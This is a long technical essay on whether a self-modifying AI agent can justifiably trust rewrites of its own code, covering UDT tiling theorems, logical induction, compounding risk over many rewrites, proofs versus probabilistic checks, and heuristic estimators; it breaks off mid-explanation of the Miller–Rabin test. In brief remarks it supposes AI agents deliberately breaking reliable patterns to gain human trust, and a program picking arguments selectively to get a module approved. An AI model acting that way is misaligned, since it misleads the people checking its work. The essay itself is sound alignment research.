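The paper's main result is about UDT 1.0. As an example of what it covers, suppose the agent can rewrite its code today so that it will run module B if an alarm sounds tomorrow. Call this action m. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will decide what to do when it hears the alarm.

Let V(a, b) be the agent's expected utility if it takes action a today and would respond to the alarm with b. Let V(a) be its expected utility if it takes action a today and leaves the response open. An ordinary action is one that doesn't modify the agent. The theorem makes five assumptions:

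- *Limited Self-Modification*: each change to the code fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is an ordinary action.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewriting the code is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it and then running B anyway. If m′ is the pretence, V(m) = V(m′, run B).
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of an ordinary action today and a response to the alarm. If the agent supposes only that it will respond with "whatever belongs to the best pair", it expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
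- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 when the alarm sounds, though it need not know which response this will produce.

The proof is a chain that starts with the value of rewriting the code and ends with the value of the best ordinary action. Here "max" means the highest value over all ordinary actions a today and, where b appears under it, over all responses b:

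1. V(m) = V(m′, run B), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m′, run B) ≤ max V(a, run B), because m′ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. max V(a, run B) ≤ max V(a, b), because running B is one of the responses.
4. max V(a, b) ≤ max V(a, "whatever belongs to the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals max V(a, "whatever looks best by itself"), by Action Coordination.
6. That equals max V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, since the agent already knows that it will do whatever looks best by itself.

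So rewriting the code is never better than the best ordinary action. The agent concludes this by reasoning about how it will choose, without predicting what it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

Almost all the difficulty is in line 4. Suppose the best pair, worth 0.90, is to carry on as usual today and run B when the alarm sounds. The agent has not yet calculated which response belongs to the best pair, so it might expect only 0.85 from leaving the response open. It would then prefer to rewrite its code today and lock in B. Faith in Joint Argmax simply rules this out.

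Demski and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a lot. They compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent doesn't have to know its later choice, but it must estimate how good that choice will be as accurately as if it did.

An agent that overestimates its later judgement also satisfies the assumption easily, and it does not want to change its code, although perhaps it should. Theorem 3 shows that an agent will be content with its decision procedure. It does not show that module B will keep its output below 100.

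The proof also contains expectations inside expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 reflection principle to handle these without contradiction, but no algorithm can compute the probabilities it describes.

### What logical induction lacks

Demski and colleagues start with a logical inductor, which is computable and can reason about its own prices, and so might seem to fill both gaps. They find that it does not fit well with UDT.

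The main problem is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. A commitment that looks good at those prices could be terrible.

They want the agent to use what it has learned since then whenever that is to its advantage, and illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the predictor first shows you some practice tosses. If the predictor asks only what you would do after seeing these particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay as if the coin were fair. An agent should treat a newly proved theorem in the same way, but nobody has worked out how to make an inductor do this.

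It isn't even clear what would count as an observation, because an agent that spends a day thinking changes its beliefs without seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete list of prices as its observation. But a sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices today, so the inductor has no useful probability for it.

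*Bayesian logical induction*, an unpublished proposal by Eisenstat that the paper describes in an appendix, is meant to fix this. It starts with an inductor whose prices already obey the ordinary rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not". Sentences that the traders deal in keep their prices, apart from some rounding. The rounding leaves only finitely many possible price lists for each day. The proposal then assigns probabilities to the long sentences that describe these lists, so that two rules hold:

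- If we suppose that tomorrow's price list is Q, the probability of any sentence φ today is the price that Q gives to φ.
- Today's probability of φ is the average of the prices that the possible lists give to φ, weighted by today's probabilities for those lists.

Suppose "B(7) ≤ 100" has a price of 0.60 today, and only two lists are possible for tomorrow, one with a price of 0.90 and the other with 0.30. The second rule requires today's probability for each list to be 0.50. Tomorrow the agent learns which list is real and changes its mind by an ordinary Bayesian update on that fact. A day of thinking then looks like an observation, which is what UDT requires.

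But an agent can also satisfy both rules trivially, by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It then assigns probability 0 to every price change that actually happens. Demski and colleagues therefore want further conditions that tie the probabilities of long sentences to those of short ones. For example, an agent that believes a claim about every x should also believe it about each particular x, even if the description of that x is very long. They conjecture that some set of such conditions would give a tiling theorem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but they have not proved one.

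### Learning which choices to trust

Another approach is to leave out the prices and set a standard for the choices themselves. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study an agent that faces one decision after another. Each time, it picks an option, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory does not define those rewards.

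The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which could be all programs that run within some time limit. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It never keeps ignoring a better promise without good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation. The rewards in these tests must then fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

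Suppose the agent decides for each reading whether to use module B or the old controller. The old controller always earns 0.95. B earns 1 if its output is safe and 0 if not, and it is safe on 98% of readings, with no pattern that the agent can detect. Consider the hypothesis "use B and expect 0.97". In tests, following it earns about 0.98 on average, which is more than the expected 0.97, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.97. The same argument applies to every other expected reward below 0.98. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must approach 0.98, and it can only get that by using B almost all the time.

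The agent can also handle choices that refer to itself. For example, one option might pay 1 if the agent's program would reject it and 0 if the program would take it, while another always pays 0.50. An agent that knew all logical truths would contradict itself, because it would prefer the opposite of whatever choice it foresaw itself making. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.50, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.50 for the safe option is always correct, while any hypothesis that recommends the other option earns 0 in every test.

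This theory has two serious gaps when applied to changes in the agent's own code. The agent is designed to seek the highest reward from its present decision, whatever the effect on later ones, but a change to its code matters almost entirely because of those later decisions. The guarantee also depends on testing tempting hypotheses repeatedly, which the agent can do by running B on a thousand readings but cannot do if each test means permanently replacing itself.

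*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous 2026 note, uses this theory to repair Theorem 3. It has not been peer reviewed, so its claims should be treated with some caution.

Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax is wrong by up to ε, so that the agent's expected value for leaving its response open is up to ε below the value of the best pair. The chain of inequalities uses this assumption only once, in line 4, and the later steps do not enlarge the error. Rewriting the code can therefore look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the alarm example, ε would be 0.05.

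The note then considers an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly, and argues that it learns the value of each pair of actions in the way just described. If so, ε shrinks to zero on average. A similar argument covers the two remaining steps of the chain, but it requires an extra assumption, roughly that the agent's action today does not change the probabilities of its possible responses to the alarm. The assumption is unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

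None of this requires the agent to test an actual rewrite. Fine-Grained Fairness makes a rewrite worth exactly as much as an ordinary pair of actions, so the agent can test the pair instead. But this assumes that a code change has no effects beyond the behaviour it fixes, and whether that is true is the hardest thing to learn about the change.

I am not convinced by the note's claim to remove omniscience. It assumes that the agent's estimates come to match the true values of the pairs and that these values stay the same from one round to the next, which is much of what one would want a theorem to prove. Each change to the code still fixes only one response, and the agent must use the same inductor before and after the change. The note lists a successor with its own inductor as an open question.

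### When should one inductor trust another?

Demski followed up Theorem 3 with the paper *Communication & Trust*, which his *understanding trust project update* of January 2026 describes as an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a special class whose effects are certain. In *Communication & Trust*, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to how real machines fail.

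Demski has since moved further from decision theory. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the work he supervises in 2026 on a page titled *Abram Demski*. He explains there that perfecting decision theory is now a lower priority for him and that he wants a model closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. The agents in this model update on what they learn in the usual way. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

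The self-trust theorem does not answer this, because it compares one program's prices on two different days. The logical induction criterion gives part of an answer. Suppose the traders in the human inductor can read the AI's prices, much as Eisenstat's traders can read the agent's past actions. If the AI's prices are reliably better on claims that people can check later, a trader that bets according to them will keep making money until the human inductor's prices are as good. People would then come to rely on the AI's verdicts about modules like B, as long as they eventually found out which verdicts were right.

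This argument gives no reason to expect the two inductors to agree on claims that people can never check. They can converge to different probabilities for a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. A good record on claims that people can check may not carry over to the others either. Demski warns, in another description of the same research for MATS, that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns and often do so on purpose.

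## How strong the guarantee is compared with a proof

Suppose the agent has two reasons to believe that module B's output is at most 100 on every reading. One is a proof in PA of "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100", and the other is a logical inductor's current price of 0.999 for that sentence. If PA is consistent, the proof guarantees that the bound holds. How strong a guarantee does the price give?

### What the criterion guarantees by a given date

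If the agent knows only that the price comes from a logical inductor, the price guarantees nothing, because a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *closure under finite perturbations*.

To see why, suppose we alter an inductor's prices on a few days and some trader exploits the altered prices. We can then build a second trader that exploits the original ones. It stores the altered prices in a table and consults the table whenever the first trader would look at a price from those days, so it always orders the same shares. It may pay different prices on those days, but it trades only finitely many shares then, and each price differs by at most 1. The second trader's worth therefore stays within a fixed amount of the first trader's. Since the first trader's gains have no limit, neither do the second's.

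"Finitely many" can be as many as we like. We could write down arbitrary prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, use an inductor's prices from then on, and still have a logical inductor. On day 1,000, one logical inductor might price the claim about B at 0.999 and another at 0.001.

A reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem can never raise a claim's probability from 0, whatever the evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor always recovers from such a mistake eventually, but this does little to help an agent that installs B before recovering.

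### The algorithm's own limits

In practice the agent would run one particular algorithm, which limits how much each trader can gain. The algorithm combines all the traders into one firm, whose total gains never exceed 1. For any given trader, the other traders together can lose the firm at most 2. A trader with weight w in the firm can therefore gain at most 3/w.

A budget of 1 is enough for a trader that buys a share in "B(n) ≤ 100" whenever the price is below 0.95, then waits for the proof. If this trader is number 100 on the algorithm's list, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰¹, so it can gain up to about 7.6 × 10³⁰. It gains at least 0.05 per round, so the bound allows about 1.5 × 10³² rounds. The bound also covers only the mistakes the trader bets on, and other prices can be wrong while it waits for a proof.

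Assuming that the trader is number 100 on the list is generous, because if the algorithm lists programs in order of length, the hundredth is only six bits long. A designer could put useful traders first, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the order of the list also strongly affects the running time, which they call "abysmal". They give no figure for it because they chose their definitions to make the theory clear.

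Each day the algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds one that works. If the firm trades 1,000 sentences and the algorithm tries prices in steps of 0.01, there are 101¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of prices, a number with 2,005 digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but whose basic idea is common in practical machine learning. They suggest that someone could use a small collection of fast traders in a narrow domain and approximate stable prices with standard methods. As of 2016, nobody had tested this. The theorems would not automatically apply to such a system, so the agent would have to judge it by how well its past predictions had turned out.

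### No computable waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computing time spent on each day and the number of days before prices settle. But they also prove a limit on whether any logical inductor over a theory like PA can come with a date by which its prices are reliable.

Suppose a computable function f told the agent how long to wait. For every sentence φ that PA proves and every margin ε, the price of φ would be above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). The agent could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence φ by running two searches side by side:

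1. Look for a derivation of φ in PA. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Look for a margin ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε. If one turns up, answer "not provable".

If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds, and f's guarantee prevents the second from succeeding. If PA doesn't prove φ, the limiting price of φ is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide, for any sentence, whether PA proves it. No algorithm can do this, so no such f exists.

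The same limit applies to the theorems about lists of sentences. A list that repeats φ every day is efficiently computable, so a general rule for when prices on a list become accurate would also give the function f. Provability induction guarantees that prices on a list of theorems will be within 0.001 of 1 from some day on, but no program can calculate such a day for every list.

### One claim among many

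The theorems about lists are the main reason to expect an inductor's prices to be sensible. The sentence "B(7) ≤ 100" belongs to many lists, such as "B(n) ≤ 100" for each reading n, "B(7) ≤ n" for each bound n, and "the nth module returns at most 100 on reading 7". Garrabrant and colleagues use lists like these to argue that the price of a single sentence eventually becomes reasonable.

Each theorem allows finitely many exceptions on each list. If an agent examines a million modules in its lifetime, all million could be exceptions. A proof, by contrast, is about one module and does not depend on whether that module belongs to a list.

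Garrabrant and colleagues also see no obvious way to make the inductor focus on one question, such as whether the module the agent is about to install is safe.

### How small risks add up

Even if the price is accurate, so that B is safe with probability 0.999, this may be good enough for one decision, but it is not good enough for a long series of them.

If each rewrite independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the agent's chance of surviving n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites if p is one in a thousand, and about the same chance of surviving a million if p is one in a million. For a 99% chance of surviving a million rewrites, p must be about one in 100 million.

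The risk doesn't have to be tiny from the start if it falls quickly enough. If the first rewrite has a 1% risk, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total risk is below 1.2%, however many rewrites there are. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

A slower fall may not be enough. Compare two agents whose failures are independent:

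- The first agent's risks are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. Its chance of surviving up to and including the rewrite with risk 1/N is 99/N, which approaches zero.
- The second agent's risks are 1/100², 1/101², 1/102² and so on. Its chance of surviving forever is 99%.

Both agents' risks shrink to zero. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee that errors shrink to zero, but not how fast, so an agent can't use them to work out which of these two cases it is in.

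### Yudkowsky's argument for something like proof

Yudkowsky uses this kind of compounding to explain why an AI that modifies itself might need mathematical proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced his paper with Herreshoff, he writes that the aim is not "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". His argument is roughly as follows:

1. A self-improving AI may modify itself a very large number of times.
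2. Some modifications can cause a catastrophe, for example by changing the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals.
3. If each of these modifications adds its own independent risk, the total risk approaches certainty unless each risk is extremely small.
4. Testing a modification on a sample of problems leaves a risk of this kind.
5. A proof does not. If the axioms are true, every theorem is true, so a billion theorems are as safe as one.

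He adds that the AI would at first make these modifications inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment where exact reasoning has a good chance of working. He limits the argument to certain kinds of modification at certain stages of development. For example, an update routine that can replace a controller's output cap of 100 might need exact reasoning, but the controller itself would not.

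The argument depends heavily on the assumption in line 3 that failures are independent. One commenter objected that failures in successive rewrites cannot be independent, because either the AI's way of modifying itself has a flaw or it doesn't. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the method is sound and never fails, and a 0.1% chance that it is flawed and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each rewrite. The risk in the first rewrite is then one in a million. If failures were independent, a million such rewrites would bring a 63% chance of disaster. But the total risk is about 0.1%, because failures can occur only if the method is flawed.

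The agent also learns from experience. After 10,000 rewrites without a failure, the probability that its method is flawed falls from one in a thousand to about one in 22 million. However, this works only for flaws that cause frequent failures. If a flawed method failed once in a million rewrites, 10,000 successes would barely change the probability.

Another objection is that a later version may find and repair an earlier version's mistakes. This is plausible for an ordinary bug, but less so when the mistake is in the code that determines what counts as a bug, since the agent may then change things that were right.

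*Contraction* is one mathematical form of the idea that mistakes get repaired. Suppose each rewrite adds at most 0.001, on some scale, to the distance between the agent's goals and its original goals, but also removes a tenth of the distance already built up. The total distance then never exceeds 0.01, however many rewrites there are. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) applies the contraction mapping theorem, the standard result behind such arguments, to goals under self-modification, though it only sketches its proofs. The hard part is showing that the agent's rewrites do move its goals back toward the original ones, including after a rewrite has damaged them.

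A commenter also suggested looking for a score between 0 and 1 that measures how healthy the agent is, with 0 meaning a permanent catastrophe. If the score starts at 0.99 and no rewrite lowers its expected value, that value is still at least 0.99 after any number of rewrites. Because the score can never exceed 1, the chance that it has reached 0 is at most 1%. This is a valid way to limit the total risk without a proof for each rewrite, but nobody in the discussion could name a suitable score or explain how to guarantee that its expected value never falls.

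I think line 3 is too strong as a general claim, but it does apply to an agent that keeps accepting modules at a fixed price, and we can show this using calibration instead of independence. Suppose the agent installs a module whenever the price of "this module is safe" is between 0.998 and 0.9995, and does so infinitely often. Suppose also that the modules come from an efficient generator and that PA can prove or refute each claim. By the calibration theorem, the proportion of true claims must come close to that range infinitely often. If only finitely many claims were false, the proportion would converge to 1. Infinitely many installed modules are therefore unsafe, however the failures are related.

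The agent could demand higher and higher prices over time, but prices can approach 1 even while rare, unpredictable failures go on forever.

### What searching does to a check

We have assumed so far that someone gives the agent a module to judge. An agent that improves itself will more likely search through many candidates and keep one that passes its check. Selecting a module this way can make a good check much less reliable.

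Suppose the agent generates a million candidate modules, of which 1,000 are sound. Its check passes every sound module and only one in a thousand flawed ones. Then 1,000 sound modules and 999 flawed ones pass, so about half of those that pass are flawed. If only ten of the million candidates were sound, about 99% of those that pass would be flawed.

A second check of the same quality would let through only about one of the 999 flawed modules if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If both checks miss the same kind of flaw, the second one adds little.

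With a proof checker, no flawed module passes if PA is consistent and the checker works. Suppose 1,000 modules are sound, but the agent can find proofs for only 100 of them. It loses the other 900, though it will lose fewer as machines get better at writing proofs, and it can choose freely among the 100. Searching through a billion candidates instead of a million would not make its choice any less safe.

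Proofs also let an agent use an untrusted program to search for arguments. A small trusted program can check any proof it finds, because no further fact can make a valid derivation invalid. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and probabilistic arguments lack it. An argument that justifies a probability of 0.999 may justify only 0.50 once an omitted fact is added. A program that searches for arguments in favour of a module will tend to find those that omit evidence against it. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gives this as the reason why separating the program that suggests from the program that verifies won't work for agents that maximise expected utility.

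A logical inductor partly addresses the problem of search. The check in the example passes one flawed module in a thousand, but a good probability estimate also accounts for how rare sound modules are. A module that passes this check should therefore have a probability of about 0.50 of being sound, not 0.999.

The theorems support this to some extent. No efficient rule can select claims on which an inductor's prices stay biased, if the proportion of true claims among those selected converges. Garrabrant and colleagues allow the rule to depend on the prices themselves, as in "all modules priced above 0.99", if it has no sharp cut-off. The proportion of flawed modules in such a selection therefore cannot settle at one half. A more general theorem about weighted combinations of sentences also covers an agent that picks the highest-priced of a million candidates each day, if it splits its choice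 between candidates that are nearly tied.

But this again holds only in the limit, so the agent's first million choices could all be bad. The theorems also require an efficiently computable list of claims. If the agent's search for modules uses far more computing power than the traders have, it may find modules whose flaws no trader can anticipate. The guarantee does not apply to those modules, so the prices offer less protection as the agent searches harder.

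### A proof has conditions too

The best argument for probabilities is that a proof doesn't make the agent certain that its machine is safe either. A proof about B doesn't protect against a wrong bound or faulty hardware. It also depends on a proof checker that may have bugs, and on the consistency of the axioms, which the agent can't prove in PA. The agent still has to judge how probable it is that each of these conditions holds.

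The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that mistakes in mathematics limit how certain we can be. It quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's story about a physicist who asked him to check calculations for a nuclear test that might have endangered all life. When Hamming objected that nobody could have done experiments at the energies needed, the physicist replied that he wanted him to check the arithmetic, not the physics. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms but not that the specification describes the real machine.

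The same essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on two major thermonuclear calculations that physicists made one summer at Berkeley. They got one right and the other wrong. The chance of a mistake matters most when a calculation gives a very small risk. Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being mistaken, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

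For a single decision, a possible error in the specification can make a proof and a high price almost equally good. If there is a 1% chance that 100 is the wrong bound, an agent with a proof faces a risk of about 1%, while an agent with an accurate price of 0.999 faces about 1.1%. The second agent would do better to spend its time on the specification than on looking for a proof.

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to a sentence depends on the same conditions as a proof. The sentence still describes an ideal computer, and the inductor relies on a theorem prover that uses the same axioms. A bug in the inductor's own code could also make the probability worthless. The uncertainty that the probability expresses is in addition to these risks.

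The difference also grows with the number of rewrites. Suppose an agent installs a million modules and checks them all against the same bound. If the bound is right, it is right for every module, so an agent that uses proofs still faces a total risk of about 1%. An agent that accepts each module at an accurate 0.999 probability of being safe should expect about a thousand of them to be unsafe.

Proofs lose part of this advantage when the conditions they depend on can fail independently each time. Random hardware faults can cause such failures, though the agent can make them much rarer by running the checker twice. Mistakes in specifications are harder to reduce. If every new module does a new job and needs its own specification, and each specification has an independent one in a million chance of a fatal mistake, then the agent has the same 37% chance of surviving a million modules as before,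 even if every proof is perfect.

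## Other evidence about a program that falls short of proof

No program can calculate in general when a logical inductor's prices become reliable. Other kinds of evidence about module B also fall short of proof, but some give an immediate bound on the error. They differ mainly in the source of the error, which may be a pattern in the program that everyone overlooked, unlucky coin tosses, or inputs that nobody tested.

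### Arguments that assume independence

Mathematicians often trust estimates they cannot prove. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is a billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, and the range contains a trillion integers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. One can be quite confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000, although proving this may require an impossibly long calculation.

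*Formalizing the presumption of independence* poses the problem of finding a heuristic estimator, which would evaluate such arguments much as a proof checker evaluates proofs. It would take a quantity and a list of arguments about that quantity, and return a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, the estimator would always return a number, even if the list were empty. It would not search for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess would depend on the ones it was given.

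Its default rule is the presumption of independence. If no argument shows how two events are related, the estimator multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose B's output exceeds 100 only when two internal flags, F and G, are both on. Three bits of the reading, x, y and z, control the flags. F is on when x and y are both 1, and G is on when y and z are both 1. If each bit is independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, each flag is on with probability 1/4. Treating the flags as independent gives a first guess of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for a failure. An argument based on the flags' shared dependence on y improves this guess. When y is 1, which happens half the time, each flag is on with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The new guess is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exactly right because only one of the eight combinations of bits turns both flags on.

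Usually nobody can check the answer like this. For example, most mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, but nobody has proved it. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a first estimate of the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, for x near N, is 1/(ln N)². Known corrections raise this by about 30%, partly because x + 2 is always odd when x is an odd prime. The estimate implies that there are infinitely many twin primes.

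Applying the same first guess to x and x + 1 implies with probability 1 that both are prime for infinitely many x. This is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* explains, these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that a missing argument would overturn the guess. If an estimator gives a one in a billion chance that B fails, the agent still has to judge separately how likely it is that someone overlooked a connection.

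A logical inductor would learn to rely on arguments like the one above after their predictions had been accurate for a while. It would not automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture because someone showed it that argument.

Nobody has found a satisfactory general estimator. The 2022 paper lists six properties that one should have and reports that no known estimator has all six. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and a proof that a quantity is at least 0 should keep its estimate from falling below 0. One natural candidate, the midpoint between the best proved bounds, fails badly. Suppose U and V are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four combinations of values is correct, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the candidate gives each combination a probability of 1/2, for a total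 of 2.

Valid arguments can also make a good estimate worse. Suppose a sum has three unknown terms, each +1 or −1, so the first guess is 0. A proof that one term is +1 moves the guess to 1. If the other two terms are −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the guess less accurate. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually make an estimate worse on purpose, so an agent could not safely accept a list of arguments from a program whose goal is to get module B approved.

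### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

Christiano and colleagues add a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit from √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78.

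Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, since it has no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall. In general, let G(Y | Π) be its estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition, called iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This requirement closely resembles the result that a logical inductor's expectations of its future prices match its current prices. But that result holds only in the limit, while this requirement must hold exactly for every quantity and every set of arguments.

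A companion condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its error and any estimate it could make from the same arguments or from some of them. If it estimated that its value for one quantity was too low whenever its value for another was high, it could improve the first by adding a multiple of the second.

An algorithm could satisfy iterated estimation in a useless way by treating questions about its own outputs as a special case and repeating its current estimate. It is also hard to work out what a complicated algorithm will estimate about itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a condition that an outsider can check: over a known collection of problems, the algorithm's errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

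Finding an accurate estimator can take too much computation. For one family of problems, about products of random quantities that follow a joint bell curve, finding an accurate estimator of a simple (linear) form is provably #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient method for that. Approximate accuracy is easier, at least under certain assumptions about the predictors.

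### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

According to *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from the Alignment Research Center, a useful estimator should be at least as accurate as running the program on random inputs for the same amount of time. The center conjectures that this is possible for every type of program, provided that the estimator also receives a short explanation of the particular program's structure. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

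The estimator must also be "mechanistic". The term has no formal definition, but it roughly means that the estimator never assumes unseen inputs behave like the ones it has seen. Suppose the only argument available supports an estimate of 0 for a program's average output, and the estimator then checks 100 of the program's 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ because it has no evidence that those inputs are related to the rest. If the program does always return 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can reach that answer.

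This strictness could help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three independent faults, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the same probability by running the whole system and counting disasters would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beat sampling for one simple kind of neural network. In a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, and the task was to estimate a given network's average output on random inputs. The method works as follows:

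1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. Use the weights to calculate, approximately, the averages and correlations of the values in the next layer. For more accuracy, also calculate higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and return the average at the last one.

Let n be the number of values in each layer and ε the typical error allowed. For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε², if ε is small enough and the function in each layer is a polynomial. The result holds on average over random weights when n is large enough, but they do not specify how large.

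The researchers also tested the method on networks with 256 values per layer. With four hidden layers (those before the output), it matched sampling's accuracy in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around one in 570,000, with a relative error below 30%. This took about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 random samples, which would usually contain no such event.

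The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. A more basic limit is that the method relies on random weights. Training can make specific higher-order statistics important, and the method would omit them unless an explanation identified them.

Such explanations may be very hard to find if the agent has only the finished program. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code except what the program does. The group therefore plans to watch a network's training and record its structure as it forms. An agent could do the same for module B only if it builds B itself. The plan is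 at an early stage, and the group says in the same overview that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

### Weighing proofs by their length

In *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, Vanessa Kosoy proposes treating formal proofs as evidence for and against a sentence. The proposal builds on an idea that Kosoy credits to a forum user called cousin_it, which gives sensible probabilities even in an inconsistent theory, where every sentence and its negation have proofs.

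If the bits of a proof are chosen by tossing coins, a 10-bit proof turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰ and a 15-bit proof with probability 2⁻¹⁵, so short proofs count for more. The probability of a sentence is the chance of getting a proof of it, divided by the chance of getting a proof of either it or its negation. If a sentence has only a 10-bit proof and its negation only a 15-bit proof, the sentence gets probability 32/33, or about 0.97.

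Kosoy also obtains 32/33, by giving the sentence the probability q that minimises a total penalty. A proof of the sentence adds (1 − q)² to the penalty and a proof of its negation adds q², each multiplied by the weight for the proof's length.

The penalties can reflect indirect evidence. For example, a proof that the sentence's probability is at least 0.9 adds a penalty only for values of q below 0.9. If this is the only evidence, every value from 0.9 to 1 is equally good, so the result is a range of probabilities. An agent that learns its successor has strong evidence for a claim can therefore raise its own probability for that claim without assuming that whatever is provable is true. A reader objected that strong evidence of strong evidence need not be strong. Kosoy replied that strengths multiply, so evidence of strength 0.9 for evidence of strength 0.9 has a strength of only 0.81.

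This approach is an attractive way to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it helps little with an untested module. In a consistent theory, no sentence can be both proved and disproved, and a sentence with a direct proof gets probability 1 however long the proof is, so weighing lengths adds nothing. If the agent has found no evidence about B, every probability from 0 to 1 has the same penalty. Kosoy suggested considering only evidence up to some maximum length, but the time needed grows exponentially with that length. Kosoy also expected the ranges to obey a version of the usual probability rules, but had not proved it.

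### Checks whose errors come from coin tosses

Randomised checks have a much clearer source of error. The Miller–Rabin test decides whether an odd number n, greater than 3, is prime:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. Call the result d and the number of halvings s.
2. Choose a random whole number a from 2 to n − 2, and find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes this round.
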